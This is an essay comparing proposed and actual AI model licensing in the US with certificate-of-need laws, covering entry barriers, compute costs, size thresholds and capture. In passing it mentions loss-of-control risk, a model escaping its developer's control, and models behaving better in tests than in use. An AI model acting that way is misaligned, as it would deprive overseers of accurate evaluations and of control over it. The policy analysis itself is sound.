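These examples show that the change can happen, but not that it usually does. Aviation is a counterexample, because Congress ended the need test for domestic airlines after 1978 but kept safety certification, and new airlines entered the market. A legislature can also reduce the risk by writing a narrow standard and giving competitors no right to a hearing, since the competitor's veto depends on procedure as well as on the test.

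### Harm to people outside the market

A surplus hospital bed mainly wastes money, whereas a dangerous AI model could hurt people who never chose to use it. Licensing could therefore be justified even if it kept out as many newcomers as a CON law does. Mark Thomas, in an April 2026 article for Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues that some harms are irreversible and too large to compensate, so the government has to act before release.

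Some opponents of CON laws accept that the risks from AI are serious. The Cato Institute published Slivinski and Mitchell's paper against CON laws on August 11, 2026. Two days later, it published an article about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The article called their cybersecurity, biological and loss-of-control risks "very much real" (Cato Institute, 2026). It considered a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US securities firms and draws on the industry's expertise.

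Many critics of licensing would rely on lawsuits instead. Gans prefers a system in which companies register and then pay for any harm they cause, and Lyons expects court cases to reveal which designs are dangerous. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues more broadly for applying existing common law to new technology. Liability costs a careful newcomer very little at the start, but it works poorly for very large harms. Suppose a startup worth $200 million releases a model that causes $20 billion of damage. The victims could recover at most 1% of their losses from the company, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it much too little reason to be careful.

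Lyons also points to voluntary restraint. Anthropic's tests showed that its Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, so in April 2026 the company withheld it from the public and gave access to a small group of firms that could use it for defence. But one example is weak evidence that other developers would do the same, since they may be less cautious or need the money more.

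A stronger reply is that licensing may not prevent the harm. Wheeler compares freely available models to pirate radio and recalls that the FCC once shut down a station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a transmitter. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* describes a model that took 384 chips and 60 days to train, at $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour. The total is about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, which many organisations could afford. A rule for frontier models would not cover a model like this, and a rule that did would apply to a great many small developers. This is a serious problem for licensing as a response to everyday fraud. It matters less if the worst dangers come only from the most expensive models, at least until cheaper ones become as capable.

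### The cost of computing

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* puts the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at around $100 million and describes such costs as an entry barrier in their own right. If computing costs already keep most newcomers out, a licence may add little to that barrier. The hypothetical $10 million approval would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but only 1% to a $1 billion run.

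Critics reply that the market is more open than it looks. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, told Congress that 11 developers reached the level of GPT-4 in 2024. The R Street essay on bootleggers and Baptists cites research finding that five or six companies have taken turns leading, with about ten more close behind, and reports that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. If the market is this competitive, licensing could do real damage by reducing that competition.

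Both sides are partly right, because the effect of licensing depends on which developers a rule covers. An expense of $10 million would be minor for a company that spends $1 billion on a model, but five times the training budget of one that spends $2 million. Some supporters of licensing recognise this. A Lawfare article on designing a licensing system warns that overbroad restrictions could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies".

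An industry with a few large firms is easier to license, because a regulator can watch five companies more easily than 500. But a few large firms can also organise more easily to influence the regulator, as George Stigler argued.

### What approval can add

Requiring approval can change how firms behave, though critics tend to treat it as a burden on newcomers with no benefit. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that this combination of testing and a veto sets approval apart from other entry barriers. The regulator probably demands stronger evidence than the firm would need to satisfy itself, so the firm does more testing. A company that plans to seek approval for future products also has a reason to protect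 its reputation with the regulator. A CON law creates much weaker incentives of this kind, because approval depends on whether a town needs more beds, and a hospital can't change that with better testing.

Approval might even help some newcomers by making buyers more confident. A bank may hesitate to buy an AI system from a company it has never heard of, but it might buy one that has passed the same test as OpenAI's. Carpenter and Ezell do not make this argument, though they cite earlier work by Carpenter and two colleagues on approval and consumer confidence. They also do not judge whether approval works well overall, even for drugs. The R Street essay would leave certification to private standards bodies and insurers, whose approval could reassure buyers without keeping anyone out of the market. This would serve buyers well, but it would do much less for people whom an uncertified model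 might harm.

Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that the drug model fits AI in its present form. A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers and customers can modify an AI model after its release, so it is unclear when a changed model needs a new approval. Drug regulators know to look for problems such as liver damage and can count them in large trials. Nobody has comparably reliable measures of catastrophic risk from AI, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.

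Enforcement is another weakness, because a developer might train a model in secret or move to a country with looser rules. However, large training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators may notice them. Even drug companies often fail to do what they promised. For drugs approved in 2008, they had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

The lack of good measures strengthens the critics' argument more than the other problems do. A regulator that can't measure risk precisely has to rely on judgment, and wider discretion gives incumbents and other interest groups more room to influence the result.

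Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could first learn from lighter rules, such as requiring companies to register models and report incidents. The US government took a similar path with drugs. It gained the power to remove products from the market in 1906, began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and didn't require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. A gradual approach would give regulators time to develop better tests before using them to keep any company out of the market. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms could happen while regulators were still learning.

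## Actual and proposed AI approval rules compared with certificate-of-need laws

In 2026 the US government skipped most of that gradual path. In June it began to control the release of some frontier models before publishing any test for them, and members of Congress have since proposed their own rules. The table below compares a CON law with the main AI rules on five questions. Its entries for the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are based on *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. A dash marks a point that comparison does not cover.

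| Rule | What must the applicant prove? | Who decides, and by what published standard? | May rivals object? | Who is exempt? | What limits delay and allows appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CON law | That the public needs another supplier | A state regulator, usually guided by a published health plan | Usually, often at a hearing | Services the state does not list; in some states, projects below a spending threshold | Varies by state; applicants can usually go to court |
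| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | That it tests its models and manages their risks | A new independent body; no detailed standard yet | Not addressed | Models that are neither advanced and general-purpose nor high-risk | Not addressed |
| Federal practice since June 2026 | Unclear, but apparently that release is safe enough | Officials whose roles are unclear; no published standard | No formal role | Models below the frontier | No published deadline or appeal |
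| MONITOR Act | That an advanced model should have approval for release, after outside verification | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | – | Less advanced models | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing before release, but the government can block a dangerous model | The Commerce Department, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | No formal role | Smaller developers, from the heavier duties | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days; hearing and court review |
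| SAFE AI Act draft | That a model meets government safety standards | The Commerce Secretary; standards still to come | – | Models below the frontier | Sponsors promise due process |

None of these AI rules makes approval depend on whether the market needs another model, and the published summaries don't mention a hearing for rivals. An unclear standard or a long wait could still hurt a newcomer.

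### An early licensing plan in Congress

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published the one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in September 2023, four months after Altman's testimony. It would have required companies to register with an independent licensing body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The senators also wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to prevent regulatory capture.

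The plan, which never became law, set no size threshold, so a start-up with a facial-recognition tool might have needed the same kind of licence as OpenAI. The senators' later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would first create a federal testing program and then use the results to draw up a plan for permanent oversight. As introduced in the Senate, the bill would require that plan to recommend licensing requirements, standards and certification procedures. This sequence is fairly close to the one Carpenter and Ezell suggest.

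### A voluntary program that works like a licence

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without a supporting statute, and the order invoked none.

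Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone, possibly because it couldn't easily check the nationality of each user of a public service. The models returned on July 1.

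OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to all its users on June 26. At the government's request, it instead started with a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

Several observers call this de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls release as it would under a licensing law, though no law calls it that. One of them, Dean Ball, a former Trump White House staff member who was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that companies needed permission but could not find out how to get it, because the government did not know what would satisfy it. Ball also expected the government to refuse every request until a standard existed. That was too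 pessimistic, since both companies had their models on general release within two weeks.

The liberal think tank Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, other developers had good reason to treat the government's requests as orders. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also describes the result as licensing in practice.

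The label fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5. Fable 5 was already on the market when the government acted, so its case looks more like a product recall. GPT-5.6 had to wait for official clearance. OpenAI had agreed to the limits, so it had no formal order to challenge in court.

In one respect, this system is worse for an applicant than a CON law. Grace Home Care could look up Kentucky's formula and could have appealed the refusal in state court, but AI developers have no comparable public document to consult. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

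Five Democratic senators complained to the administration in August about its "opaque standards", according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked which laws the government was relying on and which agencies and officials made the decisions. Informal control has kept growing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

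### Three proposals in Congress

All three proposals, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The MONITOR Act is closest in form to a CON law because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Independent organisations would verify the models. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. Formal rules would probably help newcomers, because they would at least know where to apply.

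Much would depend on how quickly the regulator could work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses an earlier proposal, notes that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. Under an approval rule, a staff shortage would also delay products. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, may not be ready for the work. Ball wrote in June that officials had fired its new head within days and that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring's crisis over Mythos.

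The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. One of the bill's three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. She wants "an outside set of eyes" on companies' work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

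The SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs they use to develop models. Such bounds could restrict supply more directly than an ordinary safety test. Limits on inputs resemble a CON law's control over beds and scanners, although the purpose is different.

A limit on growth could also make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Suppose a leading company's model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a newcomer's scores 50, and neither may more than double its score in a year. By the time the newcomer reaches 100, the leader can be at 200. CAISI could choose to avoid this by setting looser bounds for companies behind the frontier.

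The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July with Lori Trahan and others. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the original, it would leave stronger state laws in place.

The July version set unusually specific limits on the government's power to block a model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would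 have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

That procedure would have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department would probably have had to use it against Fable 5 instead of export controls, at least if the department cited an imminent catastrophe.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), left some room for a need test because, like Marcus's proposal, it weighed risks against benefits. It defined a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk. But this test applied only to ongoing assessments of the very largest developers, so it did not determine whether a newcomer could release its first model.

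### Size thresholds

A rule can spare small entrants by covering only developers above a certain size. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July bill, said it focused on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covered only developers that had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or had started such a training run. It then divided them into three tiers:

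| Developer | Revenue in the past 36 months | AI spending in the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing risk; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation for ongoing assessment |

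The July bill would reverse the pattern in Kentucky, which set stricter requirements for new home health agencies than for existing ones. The bill's heaviest duties would fall on incumbents, while a start-up that trained a model for $2 million would almost certainly have none.

The tiers could still burden a newcomer that succeeds. Suppose a start-up has raised enough money to spend $1 billion on AI over three years and its revenue passes $50 million. It would then have 90 days to publish a risk plan and put it into effect, while companies that already qualified when the bill became law would have a full year. The longer deadline would give incumbents a real but modest advantage, because a growing company could anticipate crossing the threshold and the cost would probably be small relative to its budget.

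Under the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory could spend $10 billion of its investors' money on a very powerful model, sell nothing, and remain in the lowest tier. This would help newcomers, but it would exempt some potentially dangerous developers from the stricter checks. An earlier draft went further and did not count a company as a frontier developer at all unless its revenue exceeded $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

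Computing thresholds also go out of date. Ball points out that developers need less and less computing power to reach a given capability, so a model as dangerous as today's best could soon fall below a fixed threshold. The July bill let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. Ball would use government-licensed private auditors to regulate each of the largest AI companies as a whole rather than its individual models, partly because companies may eventually change their models every day.

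### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed stronger controls than some of these bills contain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

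The waiting period is weak evidence for that charge. It would mainly delay whichever company was ahead, which could well be Anthropic, and give slower rivals time to catch up. The other requirements could help Anthropic if it can meet them more easily than its competitors, but a company can expect to benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator.

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October fits the charge better. It would let the government block a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises these details from Politico's reporting. Anthropic said the draft contained sensible policies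 that it had advocated openly since June.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. If so, the danger was that an incumbent would weaken the rules on itself rather than keep newcomers out. Stigler's theory allows for both. Others in the industry have resisted oversight more openly. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the trade group NetChoice objected that the audits in an earlier congressional draft could put developers' trade secrets at risk.

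### Evidence on entry

The first models the government restricted belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the firms that licensing is said to protect. The equivalent under a CON law would be a regulator first restricting the largest hospital in town. This fits poorly with the idea that approval rules simply protect incumbents.

Favouritism is a more plausible worry. The Center for American Progress notes that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with the company. The James Madison Institute adds that officials who can cut off a company's revenue can demand concessions, including on what its models may output.

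Secret standards probably favour companies that already know the right officials. OpenAI showed the government its plans before launching GPT-5.6 and got clearance for a broad release 12 days after the limited one. Five senators had to write a letter to find out who makes these decisions, so a start-up would have an even harder time finding out.

Delay could also hurt newcomers more than established companies. Ball explains that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors match it. Suppose that period lasts 20 weeks and approval takes four of them. An established company loses a fifth of its best sales period but can keep selling its older models. A newcomer with a single model has no income during the wait but still has to pay its staff.

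These are reasons to expect an effect on entry, but nobody appears to have measured one. Lyons's warning that licensing could "calcify into a competitive moat" is a prediction. The federal government's informal controls have existed for only about six months, and researchers would have very few companies to count.
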